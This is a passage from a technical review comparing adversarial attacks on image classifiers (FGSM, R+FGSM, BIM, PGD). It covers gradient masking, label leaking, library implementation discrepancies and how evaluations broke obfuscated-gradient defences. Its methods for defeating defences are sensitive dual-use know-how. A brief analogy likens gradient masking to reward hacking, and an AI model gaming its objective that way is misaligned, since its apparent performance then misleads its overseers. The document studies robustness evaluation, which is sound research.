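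Wong and colleagues also tried longer steps. With α = 1.25ε, about 62% of pixels reach the edge, and the relative length is about 0.89. With α = 2ε, every pixel with a non-zero gradient reaches an edge wherever it starts, so the random start affects the result only by changing the gradient's signs.

The two single-step attacks differ mainly in the perturbations they can produce. R+FGSM with ρ = ε/2 gives each pixel one of three changes, while FGSM-RS with α = ε allows any change within the budget. Wong and colleagues suspect that this matters in training, because R+FGSM leaves the changes in between out of the training data. The benefit is less obvious for a single attack on a fixed model. On the two-pixel loss, FGSM-RS with α = ε has a mean final loss of about 1.55, slightly below R+FGSM's 1.75, but such a small example cannot show which attack is stronger on real networks.

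Wong and colleagues correctly describe R+FGSM as starting on the surface of a hypercube of radius ε/2, but their printed formula omits the sign function and so adds normal noise with a standard deviation of ε/2. Implementing that formula literally would initially change about 5% of the pixels by more than ε, the maximum allowed.

### What software calls R+FGSM

Some software follows the original definition closely. The code in Villalba (2020), *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.rand_fgsm_attack*, adds the random signs, computes one gradient at the new input and takes a step of ε − ρ. It raises an error unless ρ is smaller than ε, and it clips to the valid range only at the end.

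Torchattacks, a widely used PyTorch library, has a multi-step version of R+FGSM. *Torchattacks* (Kim, 2020) describes R+FGSM as one random step followed by repeated gradient steps of ε − ρ, with clipping to the budget after each, and gives an example with two steps. In June 2026, the library's documentation listed an attack called RFGSM with a default of ten steps, a budget of 8 and an `alpha` of 2. A result labelled "RFGSM" may therefore come from an attack that computed ten gradients per image.

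The default has also changed. Older code, quoted in Snyk's *How to use torchattacks*, used a single step with a budget of 16 and an `alpha` of 8, the same settings as the ImageNet experiments. Two researchers who ran RFGSM with its default settings could have used quite different attacks, depending on their versions of the library.

The meaning of `alpha` is also ambiguous. In Kim's formula it is the size of the random step, and each gradient step has size ε − `alpha`. The Torchattacks documentation describes it only as the "step size". Under the default settings, each gradient step would have size 6 by Kim's formula but 2 if `alpha` sets it directly. Setting `steps=1` and `alpha` to half of `eps` avoids the ambiguity, because both readings then give the original R+FGSM with ρ = ε/2. Changing only `steps` would leave `alpha` at a quarter of `eps`, so the two readings would still differ.

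By default, Torchattacks runs BIM, PGD and RFGSM with a budget of 8, an `alpha` of 2 and ten steps. Because all three take ten steps, comparing them under these settings shows little about how a single-step attack compares with an iterative one. The library lists FGSM-RS separately as FFGSM, with one gradient step of size 10.

The randomised attack in MindArmour, a security library for Huawei's MindSpore framework, cites Tramèr and colleagues' paper and takes one gradient step. But MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.gradient_method* (2019) shows that it computes the gradient at the original input and adds the random signs afterwards, so the random step does not affect the gradient. With the default ρ = ε/2, the result is a half-length FGSM step plus noise.

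On the two-pixel loss, this version ends at (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, 0), with losses of 0, 2, 1 and 0 respectively. The mean loss is 0.75, the same as for the half-length FGSM step without noise. No random draw leads to the best corner. But against a linear classifier, this version is equivalent to R+FGSM, because the gradient's signs are the same at both points.

A reader could not tell the two versions apart from their perturbations, because both change each pixel by −ε, 0 or +ε and leave about half the pixels unchanged. To know which attack produced a published result, the reader needs the library's version, the number of gradient steps, the sizes of the random and gradient steps, and the point at which the code computes the gradient.

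## What is gradient masking, and which attacks get past it?

FGSM, BIM and R+FGSM all use the model's gradients to find harmful perturbations. Gradient masking occurs when such perturbations still exist but the gradients no longer lead to them. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) contrasts it with real robustness. Making a model robust moves its decision boundary, where its answer changes, further from the image. Masking instead changes the gradient's direction and can leave the boundary as close as before. The paper treats masking as a matter of degree.

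### Two solutions to the same training problem

Adversarial training with FGSM looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss on FGSM images:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L_\theta(x^{adv}_{FGSM},\, y)\right].$$

Tramèr and colleagues point out that a flexible enough model can do this in two very different ways. One is to become robust, so that no perturbation within the budget raises the loss much. The other is to have a loss that curves so sharply near each image that FGSM misses the harmful perturbations:

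$$L_\theta(x^{adv}_{FGSM},\, y) \;\ll\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\, y).$$

The training objective cannot distinguish these two outcomes, because it includes only the FGSM images and their loss is low in both. Masking is possible because the attack uses the gradients of the model being trained, so changing the weights can lower the loss either by improving the model's answers or by weakening the attack. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

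Single-step attack images made on an adversarially trained model fool other models less often than those made on a normally trained one. This should not happen if the model had only learned to recognise its own attack images. Inception v4 misclassified 39.2% of Step-LL images made on a normally trained Inception v3, but only 31.1% of those made on an adversarially trained Inception v3. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, found the same effect on CIFAR-10. An undefended network was 16.2% accurate on single-step images from another undefended network, and 31.6% accurate on those from an adversarially trained one. They suggest that adversarial training turns the gradient at the clean image towards weaker adversarial points.

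### Measuring it on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 on a mixture of clean and Step-LL images with budgets up to 16. The model was nearly as accurate under Step-LL at a budget of 16 (73.9%) as on clean images (77.6%). But its accuracy under Iter-LL at the same budget was 1.5%, so harmful perturbations still existed for nearly every image.

Tramèr and colleagues then examined this model's gradients. Their main measurement is the approximation ratio, the loss after a single-step attack as a share of the loss after an iterative one. The ratio was 19% for the standard Inception v3, as given earlier, and 7% for the adversarially trained model. These figures must be the share that the single step reaches, because the paper treats the drop to 7% as a sign that the attack has become worse. The paper's wording, that Step-LL "gets within 19% of the optimum loss", sounds instead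 like a shortfall of 19%.

| Measurement | Standard Inception v3 | Inception v3 trained on Step-LL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under Step-LL, budget 16 | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Accuracy under Iter-LL, budget 16 | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Approximation ratio of Step-LL | 19% | 7% |
| Cosine similarity of single-step and multi-step perturbations | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Average size of the gradient | 0.10 | 0.17 |

A low ratio alone does not show masking, because the standard model's ratio is already low. This is partly because an iterative attack can keep raising the loss long after the model has given a wrong answer. The drop from 19% to 7% is better evidence, especially alongside the other measurements.

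Cosine similarity is 1 for two perturbations in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. If both perturbations moved every pixel value by the full budget, a similarity of 0.13 would mean they agreed on the direction for 56.5% of the values. A similarity of 0.02 would mean they agreed for 51%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

The gradient grew by 70%, which rules out the simpler explanation that single steps fail because training just flattened the loss around each image, leaving little slope to follow. Flattening would have shrunk the gradient.

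Tramèr and colleagues also took 500 images that the model classified correctly and searched for harmful perturbations aligned with the gradient. With budgets of 10 or more, they found none for about 80% of the images. For most of the rest, they found at least 90, all at right angles to one another. An average error rate would not show this split between images whose gradients are useless to an attacker and images that are extremely vulnerable.

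R+Step-LL also beat two-step Iter-LL against this model, so the gradient at the original image gave a worse first step than a random choice. That was not true of an Inception ResNet v2 trained the same way, although its ratio also fell, from 17% to 8%.

If the masked solution exists because training can weaken the attack, then training on adversarial images made with other, fixed models should reduce masking. Tramèr and colleagues tried this and called it Ensemble Adversarial Training. The ratio recovered most of its earlier drop, reaching 13% and 18% for two Inception v3 models and 14% for an Inception ResNet v2.

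### When masking appears

Gradient masking develops during training. Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and tracked its average loss under FGSM and PGD. At a budget of 8, the two attacks raised the loss by similar amounts at iteration 4,000, but PGD raised it far more by iteration 60,000. The network's outputs on FGSM and BIM images were similar at first and started to diverge after about 8,000 iterations. Neither change occurred when they trained the same kind of network with PGD.

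The curvature can also depend on the length of the training step. Kurakin and colleagues noticed in 2016 that training with one fixed budget made networks resistant only at that budget, so they drew a random budget for each image. *SORA* (2026) calls this epsilon overfitting and reports that, for a model trained at a fixed budget of 8, accuracy under FGSM fell sharply at a budget of 2 but was high at 6. For steps in the opposite direction, accuracy was high at 2 and fell sharply at 6. This pattern accompanies catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse of resistance to multi-step attacks.

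### MNIST and the dropout exception

Tramèr and colleagues repeated the ratio measurement for FGSM on MNIST, with a budget of 76.5.

| Architecture | Ratio after standard training | Ratio after FGSM training |
|---|---|---|
| A, convolutional | 17% | 0% |
| B, convolutional, with input dropout | 25% | 8% |
| B without input dropout | 23% | 1% |
| C, convolutional | 25% | 0% |
| D, fully connected | 49% | 16% |

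Architecture D kept a fairly high ratio, probably because it was close to linear. A nearly linear model has little curvature, so a single gradient step is less likely to go in the wrong direction.

Architecture B, which uses input dropout, is the exception. Input dropout removes a random fifth of the input values each time the network processes an image in training, so the gradient comes from a slightly different image every time. Tramèr and colleagues presume that this makes the training perturbations more varied. A sharp bend in the loss at one exact point would then do less to defeat the attack. With input dropout, the trained network's error rates under FGSM and R+FGSM were almost the same, at 11.6% and 11.1%. Without it, they were 4.3% and 40.6%.

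Adding dropout to the other three architectures helped only marginally. Tramèr and colleagues left it out of their ImageNet experiments because earlier work had found that it substantially reduced accuracy there.

### A dent in the two-pixel loss

A small change to the made-up loss $L(u,v) = 2u + v - 3uv$ is enough to mask its gradient. Within a distance of 0.2 of the original image, subtract

$$(4u+2v)\,\bigl(1-25(u^2+v^2)\bigr)^2,$$

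and leave the loss unchanged everywhere else. The loss at the original image is still 0, but the gradient there is now (−2, −1) instead of (2, 1). This dent covers about 3% of the allowed square and never changes the loss by more than 0.26. The best corner still has a loss of 4.

| Attack | What happens with the dent | Final loss with the dent | Final loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Moves to (−1, −1) | −6 | 0 |
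| BIM, eight steps of 0.25 | Alternates between (0, 0) and (−0.25, −0.25) | 0 | 4 |
| BIM, two steps of 0.5 | Moves to (−0.5, −0.5) and back to (0, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| R+FGSM, ρ = 0.5 | Computes its gradient outside the dent | 1.75 on average | 1.75 on average |

FGSM now picks the worst of the four corners. BIM's first step takes it out of the dent, but the correct gradient at its new position leads it straight back to where it started. Much smaller steps don't help, because BIM then stays near the top of a tiny peak inside the dent, where the loss is below 0.1.

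R+FGSM is unaffected because all four of its random starts are outside the dent. But with a random step of length ρ = 0.02, every start is still deep inside the dent, the gradient has the wrong signs, and the mean final loss is about −5.8. Giving BIM a random start, as PGD does, would also help, since a uniformly random point in the square is outside the dent about 97% of the time.

The example is harder for BIM than the ImageNet model was. The dent completely reverses the gradient, whereas the similarity of 0.02 suggests that the ImageNet model's gradient was nearly uninformative but not reversed. Iter-LL took 20 steps at a budget of 16, which was enough to escape the bad region and fool the model on almost every image. This kind of masking mostly defeats attacks that rely on one or very few gradients near the original image.

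### Label leaking

High accuracy under FGSM can also be caused by what Kurakin and colleagues call label leaking. An ImageNet model they trained on FGSM images was more accurate on FGSM images (86.2% to 88.7%) than on clean ones (76.6%).

FGSM computes a simple, predictable perturbation from the true label, so Kurakin and colleagues believe the model learned to recognise the perturbation and work out the label from it. The effect disappeared when they trained and tested with Step-LL, which never uses the true label. It also disappeared under iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied.

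Gradient masking means that the gradient no longer leads to harmful perturbations, whereas label leaking means that the perturbation reveals the correct label. The model trained on Step-LL had masked gradients but showed no signs of leaking, since its accuracy under attack stayed below its clean accuracy. In a model trained on FGSM, the two can be hard to tell apart. In the dented example, the FGSM step lowers the loss from 0 to −6, which could turn a wrong answer into a right one. *SORA* also reports accuracy above the clean level and attributes it to the shape of the loss, with the model enlarging the region of correct answers around the FGSM image.

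Kurakin and colleagues recommend replacing the true label in FGSM with the model's predicted label. The two labels are the same for images the model already classifies correctly, so the replacement changes the attack only on images it misclassifies. In their experiment, FGSM at a budget of 8 raised accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. Only 23.4% of the clean images were misclassified, so more than half of those must have become correct under the attack. Tramèr and colleagues used predicted labels in their MNIST training for this reason, so leaking does not explain the low ratios there.

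### Masking that a random step does not escape

A random step helps when the gradient is misleading close to the image but useful a little further away. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied defences whose design breaks the gradient everywhere. They found that seven of the nine defences they examined from one 2018 conference relied on broken gradients. They broke six of these defences completely and one partially.

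Some defences include an operation that has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, which makes the gradient zero. Taking a random step first doesn't help, because the gradient is usually zero at the new point too. Athalye and colleagues ran the encoding as normal when computing the model's output, but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Their attack reduced a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 0% at a budget of about 8, compared with 50% under an attack designed by the defence's creators.

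Other defences make random changes to the image or the network each time they classify something, so each gradient comes from a slightly different model from the one that classifies the final image. An attacker can average out this randomness by computing the gradient over many random draws, which R+FGSM's own random step does not do. One such defence randomly switched off parts of the network, and its creators had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 0% at a budget of about 8 by summing ten gradients at each step of an iterative attack.

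Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defence runs a long chain of computations before classifying the image. PixelDefend, which first cleans up the image with a generative model, had a claimed accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues approximated the gradient instead of computing it through the whole chain, and reduced the accuracy to 9%.

Zero gradients can occur even in undefended models. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. For one of them, a ResNet-20, the gradient was exactly zero at the first step of PGD on all 1,000 bubble images they tried. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is computed from the difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. This model's probabilities were so close to 1 and 0 that the computer rounded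 them to exactly those values, which made the difference, and therefore the gradient, zero.

When the gradient for an image is zero, its sign is also zero, so FGSM and BIM return the image unchanged, and R+FGSM returns it with only random noise added. The random step would help only if it made the model much less confident. Mahmood and colleagues instead used a loss based on the raw scores that the model computes before converting them to probabilities.

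Random starts can fail even against a fully differentiable model. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) put a small image-cleaning network in front of an ordinary classifier. They trained only the front network, on adversarial images made with PGD, for at most one pass through the data and at a very low learning rate. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with the front network was 91% accurate on clean images and 88% accurate under 50 steps of PGD with five random restarts. Without the front network, the same attack reduced its accuracy to 0%.

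The model only appeared robust. The front network barely changed the image, so Boytsov and colleagues ignored it when computing gradients, and ten steps of PGD then reduced accuracy to 0%. A random search that used no gradients reduced it to about 1%. Five random starts had not helped the earlier attack, which suggests that the gradients were misleading across much of the allowed region and not just near the original image. The front network learned to mask gradients while training on PGD images, so multi-step training does not always prevent masking, at least when most of the model's weights are fixed.

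A more elaborate defence, called "Ensemble everything everywhere", combines noisy copies of the image at several resolutions with predictions from several layers of the network. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested it on 100 CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8. It was 61.8% accurate under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, and 54.0% accurate under 500 steps of PGD. When they computed the attack using a simple average in place of the defence's rule for combining predictions, accuracy fell to 32.6%. Averaging gradients over the defence's randomness lowered it to 27.5%, and more steps, more averaging and a different loss lowered it to 11.3%. Most of the apparent robustness therefore came from masking, and 500 steps of PGD had revealed only a small part of that.

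### Signs of masking

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- A single-step attack beats an iterative one.
- An attack that does not use the model's gradients beats one that does.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

The dented loss shows the first sign if R+FGSM counts as the single-step attack, but not if FGSM does. The Inception v3 trained on Step-LL showed the second sign, with an error rate of 36.3% on Step-LL images made on Inception v4 and 26.6% on images made with its own gradients.

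A model that shows none of these signs may still have masked gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that researchers have come to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it does not cover every case. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses the second sign to check a range of classifiers, comparing PGD with an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs. PGD was stronger against every type except the Laplace RFC, which the paper concludes has masked gradients. The comparison rules out masking severe enough to make PGD the weaker attack on the other types, but they could still have milder masking.

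## Which attack succeeds more often when the attacker has the model's gradients?

On undefended models, BIM fools more images than FGSM does, and Iter-LL fools more than BIM does. Kurakin and colleagues ran the three attacks with a budget of 16 against four normally trained Inception models, using 1,000 random ImageNet images. The table gives top-1 error rates, with top-5 rates in brackets.

| Model | FGSM | BIM | Iter-LL |
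|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, first training run | 65% (46%) | 78% (76%) | 100% (94%) |
| Inception v3, second training run | 66% (46%) | 79% (76%) | 99% (96%) |
| Inception v3 with a different activation function | 70% (55%) | 74% (74%) | 100% (96%) |
| Inception v4 | 62% (40%) | 73% (70%) | 99% (97%) |

BIM's success rate is 4 to 13 percentage points higher than FGSM's. With samples of this size, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points, so the smallest difference is only weak evidence that BIM succeeds more often.

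BIM's top-1 and top-5 errors are almost equal, so when BIM fooled a model, it usually pushed the true class out of the top five as well. With the same budget, step size and number of steps, Iter-LL found harmful perturbations for nearly all of the images on which BIM failed, so BIM's search missed perturbations that existed.

Kurakin and colleagues do not explain why. The rounding problem seen on the ballot classifiers could be the cause, though this seems doubtful here. In that problem, a fully confident model has a gradient of exactly zero for the true class. Iter-LL would avoid it because its loss is large when the target class is unlikely. But Inception v3's default training includes label smoothing, which discourages full confidence.

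### How the error rate changes with the budget

Kurakin and colleagues also measured accuracy at several budgets on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The table shows their results for a normally trained Inception v3 as error rates. The FGSM row comes from a model at an earlier point in training, with a clean error rate of 23%. The other rows come from models with a clean error rate of about 22%.

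| Attack | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 59.3% | 61.0% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| Step-LL | 69.2% | 72.8% | 72.8% | 70.5% |
| BIM | 68.6% | 71.9% | 73.6% | 74.1% |
| Iter-LL | 76.7% | 94.5% | 98.2% | 99.3% |

Only Iter-LL improves much with a larger budget. FGSM gains 4 points between budgets of 2 and 16, and BIM gains 5.5. Step-LL does slightly worse at 16 than at 8, which can happen when a single step overshoots.

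Step-LL also matches BIM to within a point at the three smaller budgets, although BIM computes 5 gradients at a budget of 4 and 10 at a budget of 8. On this model, aiming at the least likely class helped about as much as taking the extra steps. A comparison of BIM with a least-likely-class attack therefore mixes the effect of the number of steps with that of the choice of loss.

In their earlier paper, Kurakin and colleagues found that BIM was stronger than FGSM only up to a budget of about 48. Above that, BIM stopped improving, while FGSM's heavier noise kept lowering accuracy. BIM's perturbations are finer and do not always reach the limit of the budget.

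Such fine perturbations are a disadvantage if anything alters the image before the model receives it. Kurakin and colleagues printed attacked images, photographed them with a phone and classified the photographs with the same Inception v3 model whose gradients they had used. They used 102 randomly chosen images for each attack.

| Attack, budget 16 | Error on the digital images | Error on the photographs | Successful attacks that the photograph undid |
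|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 63.7% | 63.6% | 12.5% |
| BIM | 71.6% | 51.0% | 40.4% |
| Iter-LL | 99.0% | 40.0% | 72.2% |

The ranking reverses completely on the photographs. Photographs of the clean images had error rates of 20% to 29%, so Iter-LL kept only a modest effect. The samples are small. The reversed order also held at budgets of 2 and 8, but at a budget of 4 BIM had a higher error rate than FGSM, 52.0% against 47.1%. Iter-LL came last at every budget. An attacker with full access to the gradients may therefore do better with FGSM if the image will be printed and photographed, at least when the attack doesn't account for those steps.

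### A random step against a gradient step

R+FGSM and its least-likely-class form, R+Step-LL, each compute one gradient, so it is natural to compare them with FGSM and Step-LL. Tramèr and colleagues compared Step-LL, R+Step-LL and a two-step Iter-LL on 10,000 random ImageNet images, with a perturbation budget of 16. R+Step-LL's random step and each of Iter-LL's two steps had size 8.

| Model | Step-LL (1 gradient) | R+Step-LL (1 gradient) | Two-step Iter-LL (2 gradients) |
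|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 60.2% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception v3 trained on Step-LL | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2 trained on Step-LL | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The random step raised the error rate on all five models, by 6 to 10 points on the undefended ones and by 16 and 38 points on the two defended ones. When the attacker computes only one gradient, R+Step-LL is clearly the better attack here.

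Tramèr and colleagues take the gains on undefended models as a sign that the loss is generally less smooth close to the images. Some of the gain may come from the shorter gradient step. R+Step-LL takes a gradient step of 8 instead of 16, and on Kurakin and colleagues' undefended Inception v3, a plain Step-LL of length 8 produced 2.3 points more error than one of length 16. That would account for roughly a fifth of the 10.4 points that the random step added on Inception v3. It cannot account for the 38 points on the defended version, where plain steps of 8 and 16 gave almost the same error rate (25.5% and 26.1%). A cleaner test would compare R+Step-LL with an attack that adds the same random signs after a half-length gradient step, so that only the point at which the attack computes the gradient differed.

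Taking two gradient steps succeeds more often than R+Step-LL on four of the five models. The exception is the Inception v3 model trained on Step-LL. Tramèr and colleagues conclude from this exception that the gradients the model learned are "worse than random directions" for finding adversarial examples.

The two attacks differ only in their first step, so the comparison supports only the claim that a first step along the gradient at the original image worked less well than a random one. Gradients a short distance away were still useful, since R+Step-LL uses one for its second step, and that step raised the error rate to 64.8%.

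The claim also doesn't hold for the other model with the same training, the defended Inception ResNet v2. Two gradient steps produced an error rate of 41.6%, against 37.5% for a random step followed by a gradient step. With 10,000 images, chance is unlikely to explain that gap. The top-5 error rate was also higher for two gradient steps, though only slightly (16.5% against 15.0%). The gradient at the original image therefore gave this model's attacker a better first step than random signs did, even though using the whole perturbation budget in one step along that gradient (Step-LL) raised the error rate only from 19.8% on clean images to 21.4%.

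Tramèr and colleagues also tested models defended by Ensemble Adversarial Training, which adds attack images made on other models to the training data. The two-step attack beat R+Step-LL on these models too. The finding that gradients were worse than random is based on a single trained network.

### MNIST gives a less even picture

For MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues report results for FGSM and R+FGSM, both of which use the loss for the correct class. They tested five architectures, each after standard training and after training on FGSM examples with a budget of 76.5.

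| Architecture | FGSM, standard training | R+FGSM, standard training | FGSM, after FGSM training | R+FGSM, after FGSM training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64.7% | 69.7% | 2.2% | 14.8% |
| B, with input dropout | 85.0% | 86.0% | 11.6% | 11.1% |
| B without input dropout | 75.7% | 74.1% | 4.3% | 40.6% |
| C | 81.8% | 81.8% | 3.7% | 17.1% |
| D, fully connected | 92.4% | 95.4% | 25.5% | 47.5% |

The random step raised the error rate by 13 to 36 percentage points on four of the five defended models. It made no real difference on the fifth, architecture B with input dropout, which was the convolutional network with the least gradient masking.

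On the undefended models, the effect ranges from a gain of 5 points to a loss of 1.6, with no difference on architecture C. Tramèr and colleagues write in their introduction that R+FGSM "significantly outperforms" FGSM on models with and without adversarial training. Their ImageNet results for R+Step-LL support this claim, but their MNIST results support it only for some of the defended models.

### Where a random start weakens the attack

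A random step uses up part of the budget, so it should weaken the attack when the gradient at the original image is already a good guide. Wang and Zhang (2018) found this effect in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 in six ways, using three single-step attacks with and without a random start. The attacks were FGSM, Step-LL and a step towards the most probable wrong class.

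They then attacked each model with a budget of 8. Their randomised single-step attack is FGSM-RS with a step of 8, not R+FGSM. Their seven-step attack uses steps of 2, and the table lists it as PGD when it has a random start and as BIM when it doesn't. The table shows their accuracies as error rates.

| Training attack | Clean | FGSM | FGSM-RS | BIM, 7 steps | PGD, 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
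| FGSM | 44.8% | 0.9% | 31.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Step-LL | 7.4% | 2.1% | 13.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Most probable wrong class | 13.6% | 29.3% | 27.0% | 62.4% | 59.7% |
| FGSM, random start | 10.2% | 44.2% | 36.4% | 53.6% | 52.0% |
| Step-LL, random start | 8.6% | 53.4% | 43.4% | 65.9% | 64.0% |
| Most probable wrong class, random start | 10.1% | 37.4% | 29.8% | 53.2% | 51.6% |

The first two models have masked gradients, so FGSM fooled them on almost no images, while the seven-step attack fooled them on every one. Adding a random start (FGSM-RS) made the single-step attack much stronger against both. Even so, the model trained on FGSM made fewer errors under FGSM-RS than on clean images, so the attack corrected more answers than it spoiled.

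On the other four models, the random start weakened the single-step attack by 2 to 10 points. On the three models trained with a random start, Wang and Zhang also tried single steps towards the least likely class and the most likely wrong class. Random starts weakened those attacks too, by 4 to 12 points. Wang and Zhang therefore left the random start out of their own single-step tests.

Their experiment doesn't measure R+FGSM, but R+FGSM would probably have lost more than FGSM-RS did, since it keeps less of FGSM's gain on a linear loss. A random step can help even without gradient masking, as it did on the undefended Inception models, so the linear case is a guide to how much the step weakens the attack but doesn't predict the result for every network.

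Random starts mattered much less to the seven-step attack. Where BIM did not succeed on every image, the model's error rate was about 2 to 3 points lower under PGD than under BIM. A single run of PGD can therefore be slightly weaker than BIM, and its advantage has to come from restarts or from models on which the original image is a bad starting point. Both seven-step attacks beat both single-step attacks on all six models.

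### What the same number of gradients buys

Tramèr and colleagues did not run the full-length BIM or Iter-LL on their five models, but Kurakin and colleagues ran both on an Inception v3 with the same kind of training. Comparing the two sets of results shows roughly how much an attacker gains from each extra gradient at a budget of 16.

| Attack | Gradients per image | Results from | Inception v3, standard | Inception v3 trained on Step-LL |
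|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-LL | 1 | Tramèr and colleagues | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| R+Step-LL | 1 | Tramèr and colleagues | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Iter-LL, two steps | 2 | Tramèr and colleagues | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| BIM | 20 | Kurakin and colleagues | 74.1% | 76.8% |
| Iter-LL | 20 | Kurakin and colleagues | 99.3% | 98.5% |

The comparison is imperfect. BIM raises the loss for the true class, whereas the other attacks lower the loss for the least likely class. Tramèr and colleagues used 10,000 random images, and Kurakin and colleagues used 50,000. Tramèr and colleagues describe the defended network as Kurakin and colleagues' own, but its clean error rate is 22.0% in one paper and 22.6% in the other, so the weights may differ.

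These differences probably account for a few percentage points at most. Step-LL, which both papers ran at this budget, gave 69.6% and 70.5% on the standard model, and 26.6% and 26.1% on the defended one. Kurakin and colleagues also trained a second defended network for another experiment, on which BIM reached 79.0% and Iter-LL 98.4%. The gap between R+Step-LL and Iter-LL on the defended model is about 34 points, far larger than any of these differences.

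On the defended model, R+Step-LL regains much of the success that a single-step attack loses to gradient masking, and an iterative attack with the same target regains almost all of it. BIM falls between the two. On the standard model, R+Step-LL beats BIM by 6 points with a twentieth of the gradient computations, which again reflects the choice of loss. With the same target and perturbations of equal length, more steps do far better. BIM was slightly more successful on the defended model than on the standard one, so training on Step-LL gave no protection against it.

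It is still unclear which attack succeeds more often when the attacker computes two gradients. The attacker could use the second gradient for another Iter-LL step or for a second run of R+Step-LL from a new random start, keeping whichever image fools the model. Tramèr and colleagues measured only the first option, but their single-run error rates limit how well the second could do. A second run adds nothing if each image fools the model either on every run or on none, and it adds the most if every image has the same chance of fooling the model on each run.

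| Model | Two runs of R+Step-LL, possible range | Two-step Iter-LL, measured |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 70.5% to 91.3% | 78.5% |
| Inception v3 | 80.0% to 96.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 56.3% to 80.9% | 69.9% |
| Inception v3 trained on Step-LL | 64.8% to 87.6% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2 trained on Step-LL | 37.5% to 60.9% | 41.6% |

The range shows which attack succeeds more often only for the defended Inception v3. On the other four models, either attack could have the higher success rate. Clean images that a model already misclassifies are also misclassified on nearly every attack run, so the top of each range cannot be reached, but that alone does not determine which attack succeeds more often.

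### DEEPSEC and its critique

Running every attack under one setup should avoid these problems of comparison. Ling and colleagues presented DEEPSEC in 2019 as a platform for testing many attacks this way, including FGSM, R+FGSM, BIM and PGD. On MNIST with a budget of 76.5, they reported success rates of 30.4% for FGSM, 75.6% for BIM and 82.4% for PGD.

The success rates DEEPSEC reported are too low. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, re-implemented FGSM and reached a 66% success rate on DEEPSEC's own model. Earlier work had reported 100% for BIM and PGD. Carlini examined four of the platform's attacks and one of its defences and found a significant flaw in each.

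DEEPSEC also gave no measure of variation. Carlini ran its FGSM code 16 times and got a mean success rate of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. FGSM is deterministic for a fixed model and image, so something else must have changed between runs, such as the trained model or the choice of images. DEEPSEC's MNIST results for FGSM and R+FGSM differ by less than that standard deviation, so they give no reason to rank one above the other. By contrast, BIM's lead over FGSM is many times the standard deviation, and it remains after the corrections, with BIM at 100% and FGSM at 66%.

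DEEPSEC's results for defended models do not measure white-box success, because Ling and colleagues made the attack images on undefended models and replayed them against the defended ones, which is a transfer attack. They also replayed only the images that had fooled the undefended model. On CIFAR-10, this made the single-step least-likely-class attack look better than the iterative one against a PGD-trained model, with success rates of 39% and 16.3%. Carlini points out that the first rate comes from 134 images and the second from 1,000, so the iterative attack had more successes in total, 163 compared with about 52.

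*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) cites Carlini's critique and repeats several of its objections, so it does not independently confirm them. Its platform uses each defence's original code and trained weights, and reports curves instead of a single average. Curves would also help when comparing FGSM and BIM, since which attack succeeds more often depends on the budget.

### Current architectures

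No comparison from 2025 or 2026 appears to test the original, one-gradient R+FGSM on a current architecture. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025), which covers vision transformers and convolutional networks, uses two settings of FGSM and five of PGD with 20 or 40 steps. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) compares seven attacks on medical imaging models at budgets from 2 to 32, including FGSM, BIM and PGD but not R+FGSM.

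*Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) lists an attack called RFGSM, but it is the ten-step version from the Torchattacks library. The closest comparison to a test of randomisation at equal compute is between FGSM and FGSM-RS. Both compute one gradient and use a perturbation budget of 8, but FGSM-RS takes a step of 10.

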